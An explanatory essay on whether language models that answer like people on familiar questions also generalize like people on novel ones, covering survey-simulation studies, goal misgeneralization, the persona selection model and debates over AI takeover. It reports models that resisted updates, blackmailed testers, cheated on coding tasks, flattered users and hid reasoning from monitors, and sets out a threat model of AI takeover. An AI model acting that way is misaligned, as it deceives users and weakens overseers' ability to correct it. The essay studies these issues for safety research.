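# Whether humanlike behavior on familiar inputs predicts humanlike generalization on novel ones

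## What counts as familiar, novel and humanlike

Large language models learn to predict text, most of which comes from people. They often answer much as people do on questions that resemble their training text, but this similarity may not extend to questions unlike it. That matters to anyone who uses a model as a stand-in for people or hopes that a humanlike model will also be safe.

*Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar et al., 2026) draws on 70 survey experiments with nationally representative US samples, covering 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects. The paper compares these effects with ones simulated by prompting GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to answer as a range of Americans would. The two correlated strongly, and the model did about as well as pooled forecasts from people. The correlation stayed high for studies that were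 not public when the model's training data ended, so recall of published results cannot fully explain it.

Suppose a health department with no survey of its own wants to use the model to predict which of two messages will persuade more people to accept a vaccine against a disease that appeared last month. In a commentary on the study, Steve Bickley of the Queensland University of Technology warns that simulated answers may go wrong on emerging issues, in fast-moving events and for groups with little presence in online data, which is roughly the department's situation. He also notes that GPT-4 estimated effects about twice as large as the real ones. The study gives the department some reason to trust the model's ranking of the two messages and much less reason to trust its estimate of the difference between their effects. Even the reliability of the ranking depends on how the new question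 differs from the old ones.

### Where the resemblance comes from

Imitation training means training a model to reproduce or predict what people wrote or did. For a language model, developers have the model predict each next word in an enormous body of text and adjust the model's internal numbers to make the actual next word more probable. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. It may continue a question with an answer, or with more questions, as if the text were an exam.

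Post-training turns the base model into an assistant or a reasoning model by training it further on examples of requests and good replies, on people's ratings, or on problems with checkable answers. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers mostly want assistants that give correct answers, whereas a faithful model of human behavior would also reproduce people's errors and their variety. Most models the public uses have gone through both pretraining and post-training, so "what the model was trained on" includes a good deal besides human writing.

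### Degrees of novelty

An input is familiar (in-distribution, in the technical literature) if it resembles the model's training data, and novel (out-of-distribution) if it differs from that data in a specified way. The difference has to be specified because almost every input is new in some trivial way. Generalization is how a learner behaves on inputs outside its training.

In an earlier paper from the same group, *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) further trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments containing more than 10 million human choices. They called the result Centaur and tested it on material progressively further from those transcripts.

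The mildest novelty is a new item of a known kind. For Centaur, this meant new participants in experiments that its training covered. Changed wording is the next step. The training transcripts included a well-known decision task about spaceships that travel to foreign planets in search of treasure, and the test used a version with magic carpets. A further test changed the structure of a task by adding a third option to a two-option gambling game. This change is less novel than it sounds because the transcripts already contained similar games with more than three options.

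A new combination joins known parts in a way the learner has not seen before. For example, Jagadish and colleagues had people practice on rewards that followed a straight line and, separately, on rewards that rose and fell periodically. The participants then faced the sum of the two patterns and were very accurate on the first trial.

A new domain is a larger step. The group deliberately left logical reasoning out of Centaur's training transcripts, then tested whether Centaur could predict people's answers to items based on the US law school admission test. It predicted them better than plain Llama, as it had at every earlier step. But the domain was missing only from the extra training. Llama's original training almost certainly included plenty of text about logic puzzles, and quite possibly about magic carpets too.

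The last kind of novelty is a change in stakes or powers. For example, a model that has answered thousands of questions about what to do with a payment sent to the wrong account might be given control of the account, with nobody checking. The situation is new, even though the wording may be entirely familiar. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of the language-processing literature, found six main types of generalization under study: compositional, structural, cross-task, cross-lingual, cross-domain and robustness. The list does not include changes in stakes or powers, though these arguably matter most for safety.

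Researchers can partly measure novelty. *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) lists common measures, including statistical distances between training and test data and, for language models, perplexity, a rough index of unfamiliarity based on how poorly the model predicts a text. But developers seldom disclose their training data, and test items can leak into it, a problem known as contamination. The paper cites a finding by Li and Flanigan that ChatGPT did surprisingly well on benchmarks published before its release and much worse on later ones. Theory doesn't solve the problem either, because the main mathematical guarantees about generalization assume that new data come from the same source as the training data, and no guarantee covers the general case where they do not. Many different rules can fit the same training data but give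 different answers on other inputs, a condition called underspecification.

### How people generalize

To judge whether a response to a novel input is humanlike, we need some idea of how people respond to novel inputs. *How Can We Characterize Human Generalization* (Thalmann and Schulz, 2025) describes three mechanisms. People apply simple rules, for example that a face belongs to family A if its nose is small. They judge a new case by its similarity to cases they remember. They also apply abstract rules, which carry over to material that shares no surface features with the original. For instance, seven-month-old infants who have heard syllables in an ABA pattern recognize the pattern in new syllables.

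In category-learning experiments, people tend to start with a simple rule and shift slowly toward remembered examples as the same examples recur. Before that, they have to work out which features of the task matter, using background knowledge. When the relevant feature changes, they have trouble ignoring the old one.

Humanlike generalization can be poor generalization. Ilievski and colleagues describe people as excelling at learning from few examples and coping with unfamiliar data, unlike statistical systems, which struggle outside their training distribution. Thalmann and Schulz focus on people's failures. In an experiment by Vermaercke and colleagues, people and rats learned to sort stimuli into two categories. In one version a simple rule sufficed, and in another they had to weigh two features together. Both species learned both versions equally well. On new stimuli, the rats did about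 as well in either version, but the people got markedly worse at the one without a simple rule. People also tend to approximate a curve with a straight line, and long practice on one memory task does little to improve their performance on very similar ones.

Thalmann and Schulz conclude that AI systems use the same three mechanisms but differ in how they abstract patterns and apply them. For example, a network may recognize cows by the grass they stood on in its training pictures. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) reports that people who met an invented verb readily extended it to new sentence forms, even when they attached no meaning to it. Language models generalized differently, in kind as well as in degree. The result covers only one invented verb, but it concerns grammar, where one would expect a language model to be closest to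 its sources.

### Success, likeness and safety

Humanlike generalization means responding to novel inputs as people would, with the same errors and disagreements. This is different from responding correctly or safely.

The rats show that a learner can succeed without being humanlike. A model with their record would beat people at the harder sorting task because it doesn't generalize as people do. A model can also be humanlike and wrong. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) tested people and language models on everyday cause-and-effect problems, then changed a single word so that the correct answer changed. Both people and models made mistakes on the changed problems. For example, both tended to miss that the soup in one problem should get colder.

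Neither property makes a model safe. Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to reduce people's intention to get a COVID vaccine. Bickley observes that a model that refuses to write such posts might still help someone choose the most damaging ones, and the better it predicts people, the more damage it could do. A model can also be unsafe because it behaves like people. Some people with sole control of an unaudited account would steal from it, and a model that stole at the same rate would be humanlike in this respect.

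A system can also be safe without completing the task or behaving much like a person. For example, a system that stops at every unfamiliar request and hands it to an operator is safe when a delay does no harm.

### Three measures of likeness

Researchers usually measure likeness in one of three ways, and the choice can decide the verdict.

One measure is the correlation between average answers, which Ashokkumar and colleagues used to check whether the model's averages rise and fall with people's. Multiplying all of a model's predictions by two doesn't change the correlation, so GPT-4's predictions could correlate strongly with real effects while overestimating them about twofold. Averages also hide how much answers vary. *Beyond Averages* (2026) found that models reproduced differences between experimental conditions reasonably well but missed the variability and extremes of human answers,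 particularly in how many items people said they would buy.

Another measure is the probability that the model assigned to each response a person actually gave. Researchers report it as an average negative log-likelihood:

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here $y_i$ is a person's response, $x_i$ is everything the model saw before it, and lower scores are better. On the magic-carpet task, Centaur scored 0.51 and plain Llama 0.63. Undoing the logarithm gives typical probabilities of about 60% and 53% for the choice a person made. On the logic items, Centaur scored 1.65 and Llama 1.92, or about 19% and 15%.

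This measure evaluates predictions of individuals' choices, but in a multi-step experiment the model is given the person's earlier choices before it predicts the next one. A good score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model would behave like a person if it made every choice itself. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur on a card-sorting task that its extra training had not included, in which the player must infer a sorting rule and notice when it changes. Centaur kept using old rules after they had changed, and abandoned correct ones, substantially more often than people do. A model specialized for the task also predicted people's choices better than Centaur did. The evidence on Centaur outside its training is therefore mixed, even without considering stakes.

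The remaining measure is the distance between response distributions, which suits questions on which people disagree. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, use total variation distance: add up the absolute differences between the two sets of percentages and halve the sum. They convert it to a score in which 100 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than spreading the answers evenly:

$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{\text{TVD}(\text{people}, \text{model})}{\text{TVD}(\text{people}, \text{uniform})}\right)$$

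In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, a train will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill two. If 80% of people would flip the switch, a model that predicts 70% is off by 0.10. That is a third of the 0.30 error from predicting an even split, so the model scores 67. A model that predicts 100% gets the majority choice right but is off by 0.20, so it scores only 33. (In practice, Hu and colleagues divide by an average over each dataset, because the formula breaks down when people split evenly.) The best of the 45 models they tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80, and ten scored below zero. Those are 2025 models, so the figures are more useful for understanding the test than for judging what current systems can do.

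The measures can disagree about the same model. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) tested four models on a US attitude survey and a values survey covering 63 countries. The models reproduced overall distributions reasonably well, but none beat the strongest simple baseline at predicting individuals' answers. On the values survey, every model was 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than a baseline that used only demographics. The models also exaggerated group differences. Political leaning explained about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to roughly 67% of the variation in the models' simulated answers. This error would hurt the health department if it used such a model to decide which group to address. On a similar targeting task, the models picked the wrong group in half of the US cases. The larger models did no better than the smaller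 ones.

Matching people's answers on familiar questions is weak evidence that a model is humanlike underneath if the questions' wording alone predicts those answers. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) compared three recent models with a crude method that predicts survey answers from similarity in wording, and the models did not always do better. Errors are more informative, but the evidence from them is mixed. *CogBattery* (2026) found models whose results shifted between conditions in the same direction as people's but whose mistakes differed. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) compared errors on 56 reasoning tasks and found that models and people made similar kinds of mistakes, though order effects were weaker and less consistent in the models.

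### Why safety proposals depend on the answer

A pollster may lose money if a model stops answering like people on new questions, but some proposals for safe AI depend entirely on the likeness holding. The best-known is *Cognitive Emulation* (2023), in which the AI company Conjecture proposed designing AI that would be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess." The system's abilities should stay within human bounds and, when in doubt, it should fail in the ways people do, since laws, workplaces and audits already cope with human failures. Conjecture would consider the design successful if emulations could replace the people in any scheme without drastically changing what happens. *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and a Humanist Future of AI* keeps this as the final phase of Conjecture's plan, which the company justifies by saying that people can understand and audit humanlike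 reasoning and that existing institutions already fit it.

Conjecture does not expect ordinary imitation training to produce this. It sees current models as black boxes that think in an alien way, and it wants engineers to build humanlike reasoning deliberately, from parts they understand. Its standard is therefore stricter than any of the three measures, all of which compare outputs. But the substitution test has the same weakness as the health department's decision, because engineers can run it only on situations they have thought of. An emulation that matches people in those situations but not in others would pass. Its behavior would then lack bounds in the unfamiliar cases, where Conjecture wanted them.

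Conjecture's proposal would have limits even if a system were perfectly humanlike. In a footnote, Conjecture says that it does not consider humans "inherently aligned" and does not expect human thinking to hold up unusually well in sufficiently strange conditions. It relies instead on people knowing from experience roughly where human judgment works acceptably and where the damage from its failures stays limited.

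## The view that human imitation fails outside its training data

The best-known argument for Conjecture's doubt about imitation training comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. He begins with the training task itself.

### Predicting a person and being one

Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) argues that predicting a text can demand more ability than writing it. Its example is a web page that lists large numbers, each followed by two primes that multiply to give it. Whoever made the page chose the primes and multiplied them, which is easy. A model reading from left to right sees the product first, so it would have to factor the product to predict the primes, which is much harder. Yudkowsky doesn't expect a language model to factor large numbers, but much ordinary text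 is also harder to predict than to write. For example, a scientist learns the result of an experiment by running it, whereas the model has to predict the results section from the text before it.

Training penalizes a model on each next word by its negative log-likelihood, the measure also used to score Centaur. Yudkowsky imagines someone who is told to make up random words and says "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo." Saying "mongo" takes no skill, but predicting it does. A model that gave it a one-in-a-million probability would incur a penalty of 13.8, while a mind that knew the speaker well enough to give it 20% would incur only 1.6. Training therefore continues to reward better prediction long after the model can make up nonsense as well as anyone.

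Training also rewards a model for predicting which mistakes a writer will make, and a model can do that without being prone to those mistakes itself. Yudkowsky concludes that predicting human text is a different and harder task than being human, so it would be surprising if models ended up thinking as people do.

Some readers objected to calling the task "harder" than being human, because being human has no fixed level of difficulty. One commenter pointed out that a conclusion about how models think only needs the task to be different. Even so, the task continues to reward ability beyond the human level. This rules out the idea that a model trained on human text can never surpass people, but it leaves open how the model makes its predictions. Copying the way people think might be an efficient way to predict them.

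*LLM cognition is probably not human-like* (2023), a post that builds on Yudkowsky's, grants that imitation is often an effective way to predict, but argues that good predictions don't prove that the predictor works like the thing it predicts. A programmer can work out what a short program will print without tracing the machine instructions a computer would execute. Similarly, a model might produce humanlike output through alien cognition, meaning internal processing unlike a person's.

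Another of the post's examples is a hypothetical model trained only on the logs that computer programs print. The model might infer which program produced a log and work out what that program would do next, or it might store patterns from many logs and interpolate between them. Both methods do well on familiar logs, but they can give different predictions for an unfamiliar program. If language models predict people by the second method, their good record on familiar questions is little evidence of how they will do on unfamiliar ones.

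The post also treats shared mistakes as weak evidence of shared thinking. In one example, a transcript shows someone setting a variable to 3 and the computer then reporting it as 4. Nobody can say what the computer "should" report next, and a model and a hurried person could make the same guess for different reasons. A commenter suspected that models do much the same thing as people making snap judgments, and proposed training a person and a network on the start of the same partly predictable sequence, then checking whether the same later parts surprise them both. The post's writer doubted that comparing errors could ever settle what goes on inside. But the proposal is still a good test of generalization, because it compares the person and the network on material that neither has seen.

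### The actress who plays a drunk

Yudkowsky also compares the predictor to an actress. If she knows you well enough to guess your errors, she can reproduce them in her performance without being as error-prone as you are. In a later version, which Zack Davis's dialogue *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* gives to an invented pessimist, the actress plays a drunk. The pessimist says that predicting a conversation in a bar requires knowing what the drunk people know, and that being drunk would just get in the way. By the same reasoning, a system could predict what nice people do without being nice.

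Davis's optimist replies that the actress doesn't need to be drunk as long as she stays in character. The pessimist answers that her performance doesn't reveal what she is trying to achieve. An AI needs a model of a nice person to predict what one would say, but the pessimist sees no reason for that model to end up in control of the whole AI, just as a worker's beliefs about what the boss wants don't take control of the worker's brain.

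The optimist then makes what I think is the best objection in the dialogue

One objection to the actress analogy is that it assumes an agent who existed before the role and merely uses it. An actress has wishes before she takes any part. The optimist says a language model isn't an agent that has a model: "The model is the model." The pessimist answers "For now," because he expects any system that does powerful thinking to search for ways of reaching goals. The analogy therefore depends on a forecast about future systems, and it can't by itself show that training gives today's networks anything like the actress's own wishes.

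### From rewarded behavior to alien drives

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, make the fullest case for this view in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their argument concerns an AI's drives, meaning whatever inside the AI steers it toward some outcomes rather than others. The steps below combine AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) with premises from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025). The label after each step shows whether it concerns generalization or power.

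1. Training rewards outward behavior and keeps whatever drives happened to produce it. Prehistoric people who sought energy-rich food were likelier to survive, but what their descendants inherited was a taste for sugar. (Generalization)
2. The resulting drives are strange and hard to foresee. Someone who knew only the rules of natural selection would hardly have predicted the peacock's tail. (Generalization)
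3. In new conditions, the drives stop matching what the trainers wanted. People can now satisfy a sweet tooth with sucralose, which contains no energy. (Generalization)
4. An AI with more control over its surroundings than it had in training can satisfy its drives in ways that were previously out of reach, such as drugging people so that they express happiness. (Both)
5. The world that would satisfy these drives best is basically worthless to people. (Generalization, to the most extreme case)
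6. A superintelligent AI could take over and create that world. (Power)

The steps can fail separately. Someone might accept that models have strange drives but expect people to notice and correct them before any system grows too strong. Carlsmith also takes strange drives seriously but argues that an AI could still follow instructions safely. But humanlike drives would not remove the danger in the last step, just as they would not protect the unaudited account.

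The early steps of the argument rely heavily on a comparison with evolution, which *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) disputes. Natural selection can only change the genome, which holds none of what an animal learns in its lifetime. AI training adjusts every parameter in the network, which makes it more like learning in a brain. Such learning can shape values predictably, as when a child raised where everyone considers lending at interest immoral comes to consider it immoral too. This is a strong reason to expect closer control over a model than evolution had over us. But even fine control over what a model does on its training inputs doesn't determine what it does on other inputs, and the argument about drives requires only that the two can differ.

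Yudkowsky and Soares list evidence from real systems in *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, a page of their book's online supplement. The list covers models from 2025 and earlier that blackmailed people in tests, chose to let someone die rather than undergo an update, cheated on coding tasks, praised Hitler, flattered users, or fed users' delusions. Barnett and colleagues reply that every item is recognizably human. This is a fair objection, because the list is evidence that models can be unsafe but much weaker evidence that they are unlike people.

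Other examples on the same page fit the claim better. Pairs of models left to talk to each other drifted into gibberish. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, repeatedly walled Minecraft players into a small box while trying to protect them. Few people asked to protect a friend would do that. Still, we can't infer from a few odd cases how often models depart from human behavior.

### Pachocki's more moderate claim

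Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, reaches a more limited conclusion from a similar starting point. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), he argues that machine intelligence comes from a fundamentally different process than human intelligence, so "we cannot assume it adheres to human principles by default," or that it generalizes from them as a person would. This puts the burden of proof on anyone who assumes the likeness holds, but the claim can be true even if current models turn out to generalize quite like people.

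Alignment is the problem of getting AI to try to do the right thing by human standards, and Pachocki calls generalization its fundamental challenge. As models grow more capable, they work with higher-level concepts and in settings that are less and less like their training. He also says nobody has a satisfactory theory of generalization and thinks one is unlikely to arrive soon without help from more powerful AI.

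Pachocki sees a weakness in each of the two main ways developers now try to instill good conduct. Rewarding good conduct during training can work very well in the average case, but it depends on which situations the training covered. The other approach builds on what the model has already learned from human text, for example by steering it toward the well-behaved characters in that text. With this approach, he worries that further training on very hard objectives can teach the model to distort its good-sounding thoughts to justify whatever achieves the goal.

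On Pachocki's account, a model might acquire something like human principles and then follow them less reliably as developers train it harder, whereas the actress argument treats the human likeness as a performance from the start. If he is right, some kinds of further training should make models generalize less well, which researchers can test by comparing versions of the same model from before and after that training.

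### What the view predicts

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that models are helpful to most users most of the time. Their theory predicts this, because ordinary use resembles the conditions for which developers trained the models. They recommend looking at strange and high-pressure situations, where they expect a kind system to behave differently from one whose drives merely coincide with kindness.

They also expect models to know what good conduct is without reliably acting on it. Their example is ChatGPT, which, if asked, would say that encouraging a delusion is harmful, but which encouraged delusions in some long conversations. This prediction is useful for safety because it means that a model's answers to ethical questions are poor evidence of what it will do. But it doesn't distinguish alien drives from humanlike ones, because people also do things they know are wrong. To distinguish them,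 an experiment would have to put people and models in the same unfamiliar situation and find that they act differently.

The theory doesn't say which strange drives a model will have. The book calls a mature AI's preferences "practically impossible to predict," and its best-known illustration is about food. An alien who knew what evolution had rewarded might expect people to crave bear fat with honey and salt, when what they actually crave is ice cream. (The writer of *And it was surprisingly good* went and tried the bear fat, with the result in the title.)

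### Can anyone test it?

Barnett and colleagues, who run the AI company Mechanize, think this vagueness makes the theory "functionally unfalsifiable," because it makes predictions only about future superintelligence and none about the systems that come before it. Millions of people use AI every day in situations that its training never included, often giving it new tools, and they rarely if ever catch it plotting against humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares call this behavior noisy evidence because developers trained the models to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could dismiss anyone's good behavior this way. A coworker who brings cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

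Carlsmith also complains that people worried about AI often apply evidence inconsistently, counting a model's bad behavior in unfamiliar situations as evidence that alignment is hard but not counting good behavior there as evidence that it is easy.

Davis's pessimist replies that if you lend a con man $5 and he pays it back, you haven't learned that you can trust him with more, because he may have repaid you so that you would lend him more. Some failures would appear only when the stakes were real, and with a powerful enough AI, that might be too late to learn from them.

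How much this reply explains depends on how patient the con man is. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that a borrower is a con man. An honest borrower repays a small loan 99% of the time, and a patient con man 95% of the time. After ten repaid loans, the chance that the borrower is a con man falls only to about 7%. If con men are impatient and repay only half of their small loans, the same ten repayments lower the chance to about one in 8,000.

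So the reply protects only the part of the theory about an AI that can tell a test from the real thing, has something to gain by waiting, and plans accordingly. It doesn't cover a model that has simply learned the wrong rule. Davis's optimist gives the example of a program trained to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a video game level. When researchers moved the coin, the program kept going right. It wasn't hiding anything, and a simple test exposed the mistake. Moving the coin in a few percent of the training levels was enough to fix it. The pessimist asks whether anyone would have predicted that particular failure in advance, which is fair, but testers can find a failure they didn't predict if they try the right kind of change.

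Yudkowsky and Soares think engineers can test their ideas only on AIs too weak to take over, and that those ideas must then work the first time on an AI strong enough to do so. Barnett and colleagues don't see a sharp line between the two. They point out that Microsoft is hard to shut down but can't conquer the world, and they expect AIs to pass through a long middle stage like this, in which people can find and fix problems. A long middle stage would help with failures like the one in the coin example. It would help less with an AI that behaves well only until it has enough to gain from misbehaving, because that AI could still have reason to behave well throughout the middle stage.

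Monitoring a model's reasoning could help test this view without waiting for a disaster. OpenAI monitors the reasoning that its models write out before they answer, and tries not to reward or punish that reasoning in training so that the models have no direct incentive to hide anything there. But Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely on this method less and less, partly because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and partly because they can now do much more without writing their reasoning out.

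## The view that training on human text makes models generalize like humans

Optimists start from the same fact as Yudkowsky, that models learn by predicting human text, but draw the opposite conclusion. One argument is that a model needs human concepts to predict human writing and learns them early, so later training can build on them. Another is that neural networks often learn the rule their developers intended, even though countless other rules fit the same data.

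### Human concepts come early

Suppose developers train a model to refuse requests to forge receipts. A model with no concept of fraud might learn only a list of phrases to refuse, and would then agree to backdate a contract. A model that already had the concept could learn to refuse fraud in general, including backdating the contract. If pretraining makes the general rule easier to learn than the list, training on a few familiar cases may determine how the model behaves in many unfamiliar ones.

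In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for concepts of this kind in copies of the open model OLMo-3 7B saved at 17 points in pretraining. They had each copy write about a character who wants to cause harm and about a harmless one, averaged the model's internal activity over each set of texts, and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction in the model's internal space that roughly represents evil. Adding it to the activity while the model writes makes the text more malicious. They repeated this for flattery, rudeness and humor.

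Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and directions from early pretraining still worked on the finished assistant. However, the earliest directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to the final ones (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated), and humor barely emerged even by the end. In another model, Apertus 8B, directions for evil had almost no effect on the assistant unless they came from late in pretraining. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that simple classifiers could read emotions just as well from base models' internal activity as from assistants'.

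A model can have a concept without acting on it. It needs the concept of cruelty both to write a villain's lines and to avoid being cruel, and Yudkowsky's actress has every concept the optimist could want a model to learn. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) compared an ordinary model with one whose pretraining had promoted a desired character from the start. At the end of pretraining, the ordinary model scored 49.3% on a test of the desired values and the other scored 52.1%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Most of the gap between them appeared only after post-training. Concepts learned early may give post-training something to build on, but which rule post-training will produce is still an open question.

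### From arithmetic to goodness

In *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, Davis's optimist argues that the actress analogy leads to a false conclusion. If predicting drunk people doesn't make you drunk, then learning to predict the answers to arithmetic problems shouldn't make a network able to do arithmetic, but it can.

The optimist's example is modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock, so that 8 + 6 = 2 on a 12-hour dial. Researchers train a small network on some of the possible sums and test it on the rest. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how such a network computes its answers in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. The network first memorized the training problems, then gradually built a general method, and finally lost the memorized answers. The method places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles.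 On the 12-hour dial, 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. These add up to 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, the position of 2.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that small changes in a network's design could produce a different method. Their "Pizza" networks also put the numbers on a circle, but they use the midpoint between the two inputs. The midpoint between 2 and 4 lies toward 3 on the dial, and the midpoint between 8 and 10 lies toward 9. Both pairs add up to 6, and every other pair that does so has its midpoint somewhere on the line from 3 to 9. Each total has its own line, so the line reveals the answer. For inputs $a$ and $b$ on a dial with $p$ numbers, the two methods score a possible answer $c$ as follows:

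$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}$$

$$Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \left|\cos\frac{\pi k(a-b)}{p}\right| \cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}$$

Here $k$ sets how far apart consecutive numbers sit on the circle. Both scores peak at the right answer, but Pizza's extra factor shrinks to zero when the inputs lie opposite each other. Their midpoint is then the center, where all the lines cross. Networks compensate by using several circles with different spacings. One Pizza network got 32.8% of sums right with a single circle and 91.4% with three. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) later argued that Clock and Pizza networks carry out the same procedure at a more abstract level.

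The optimist argues that an enormous number of functions fit the training sums but get other sums wrong, so anyone who merely counted the possibilities would expect the network to fail on those. It succeeds because of its inductive bias, a learner's tendency to settle on some of the rules that fit its data rather than others. The pessimist replies that a well-posed mathematical problem has one consistent solution, and that the same thing is "definitely, definitely not going to work for 'goodness.'"

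The example defeats the bare counting argument, but its test sums are only mildly novel. Zhong and colleagues used 59 numbers, which allows only 3,481 ordered sums, and the test sums recombine numbers that appeared in training. The right answers also didn't show whether the method was humanlike, because they could come from Clock, which resembles the way people read a clock, or from Pizza, which few people would think of.

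For messier tasks, the pessimist expects learned functions to contain "weird squiggles," inputs that look ordinary to us but produce strange behavior. The optimist answers with word embeddings, lists of numbers that place words with similar uses near each other. Word2Vec and FastText learned from different texts, and their lists for the same word look unrelated. In *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) took about 20,000 words that both systems knew and described each one by its similarity to 300 anchor words. This is like comparing two maps with different orientations by measuring each town's distance from the same landmarks. The average cosine similarity between the two systems' versions of a word rose from 0.01 for the original lists to 0.86 for the new descriptions. The finer detail matched less well, with only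 about half of a word's ten nearest neighbors in one system also among its ten nearest in the other.

The optimist concludes that the statistics of English determine most of this structure. The pessimist replies that knowing how things are is different from wanting the right things, and that the danger comes from systems that search for new ways to reach their goals. His reply is fair about embeddings, which support the argument about early concepts but don't act. The experiment also compared the two systems only with each other, not with people.

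The two also disagree about flawed training data. The pessimist says human raters make mistakes, so training will favor a model that learns what pleases them. The optimist points out that networks can learn to read handwritten digits from data with twenty noisy labels for every correct one, provided the correct label is slightly more common than any particular wrong one. Random mistakes usually meet that condition, but it fails if raters consistently prefer flattery to an unwelcome truth, because the wrong label is then the most common one.

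### The agent that ran right

The agent that ran past the coin is better evidence for the pessimist. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reported that it still dodged obstacles skillfully on its way to the wrong goal. In training, going right and getting the coin had earned the same reward. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, only slightly more often than a program that ran and jumped to the right at random.

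*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that placing the coin at random within the rightmost fifth of each level during training was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. The optimist takes this to mean that such failures have ordinary causes and easy remedies. Another of Langosco and colleagues' agents, which learned to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze, was harder to fix. When they let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around that corner during training, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

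The pessimist objects that people explained the coin failure only afterwards, whereas with very powerful systems they will have to predict such failures. Langosco and colleagues took the ideas for the cheese maze and a key-collecting game from earlier proposals, so researchers can foresee some of these problems by asking what always occurs together in training. But the maze agent's behavior was more persistent than they had expected. They also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. Training had not established whether color or shape mattered. Nobody can list everything that happened to coincide in a language model's training text, and the pessimist expects "thousands and thousands" of such cases there.

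These game agents learned from rewards alone, without any human-written text. A model pretrained on text describing what coins are for in games might favor the coin from the start. Anthropic's account of its assistants is mainly about whether pretraining helps language models in this way.

### Anthropic's persona selection model

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) named an idea that others had discussed for years. To predict stories, speeches and forum threads, a model has to learn how many different characters behave, including real people, invented people and fictional AIs. Post-training then selects one of these characters, the Assistant, and refines it. People who use a chatbot mostly interact with the Assistant, much as a reader deals with a character and only indirectly with the author.

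To predict how training will generalize, Marks and colleagues ask what sort of character would give this response to this input, and expect the Assistant to become more like that character. In its strictest form, the idea is Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{character} \mid \text{response}) \propto P(\text{response} \mid \text{character}) \times P(\text{character})$$

Suppose a model assigns a 98% probability to the Assistant being conscientious and 2% to it being malicious. The conscientious character would slip a security hole into someone's code 1% of the time, and the malicious one half the time. A single training example of unrequested sabotage would raise the probability of the malicious character from 2% to about 50%. If the user had asked for the security hole, perhaps for a class, both characters would be about equally likely to write it, and the probability would stay near 2%. Experiments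 have had similar results. Models trained on insecure code began to talk about harming people in unrelated conversations, and adding an explicit request for insecure code to the training prompts prevented this. Another model, trained to use archaic bird names, said that the United States has 38 states, as if it were the 19th century.

The theory predicts that a model's behavior in new situations will look familiar even when it is wrong or dangerous, and that dangerous behavior will have familiar causes such as ambition, paranoia or resentment. For example, a Claude model running a vending business told a customer it would deliver an order in person, wearing a navy blazer. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a few words about hiding a secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was to make paperclips, a common motive for AIs in stories about takeover.

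Marks and colleagues limit the theory to what the Assistant intends. Models have said that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, and Marks and colleagues attribute such mistakes to the model's limited ability to portray the character, just as a novelist who doesn't know chemistry might get things wrong when writing a chemist. This is plausible, but it could be used to explain away almost any odd behavior, which is close to the complaint that Barnett and colleagues make about Yudkowsky. A fair test would need tasks that the model clearly has the skill to do as a person would. The theory is also less useful for situations with few precedents in human writing, such as being switched off or working alongside thousands of copies of oneself. For those cases, Marks and colleagues want developers to write new role models into the training data.

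It is unclear how much of an assistant's behavior is explained by the character the model plays. At one extreme, the model is an alien agent that plays the Assistant and could stop doing so in a sufficiently unfamiliar situation. At the other, the model is like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals of its own. In between, post-training might create a simple switch between characters. For example, a model trained to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics might answer those questions as a character whose knowledge stops in 2020. The system would then deceive people even though none of its characters lies.

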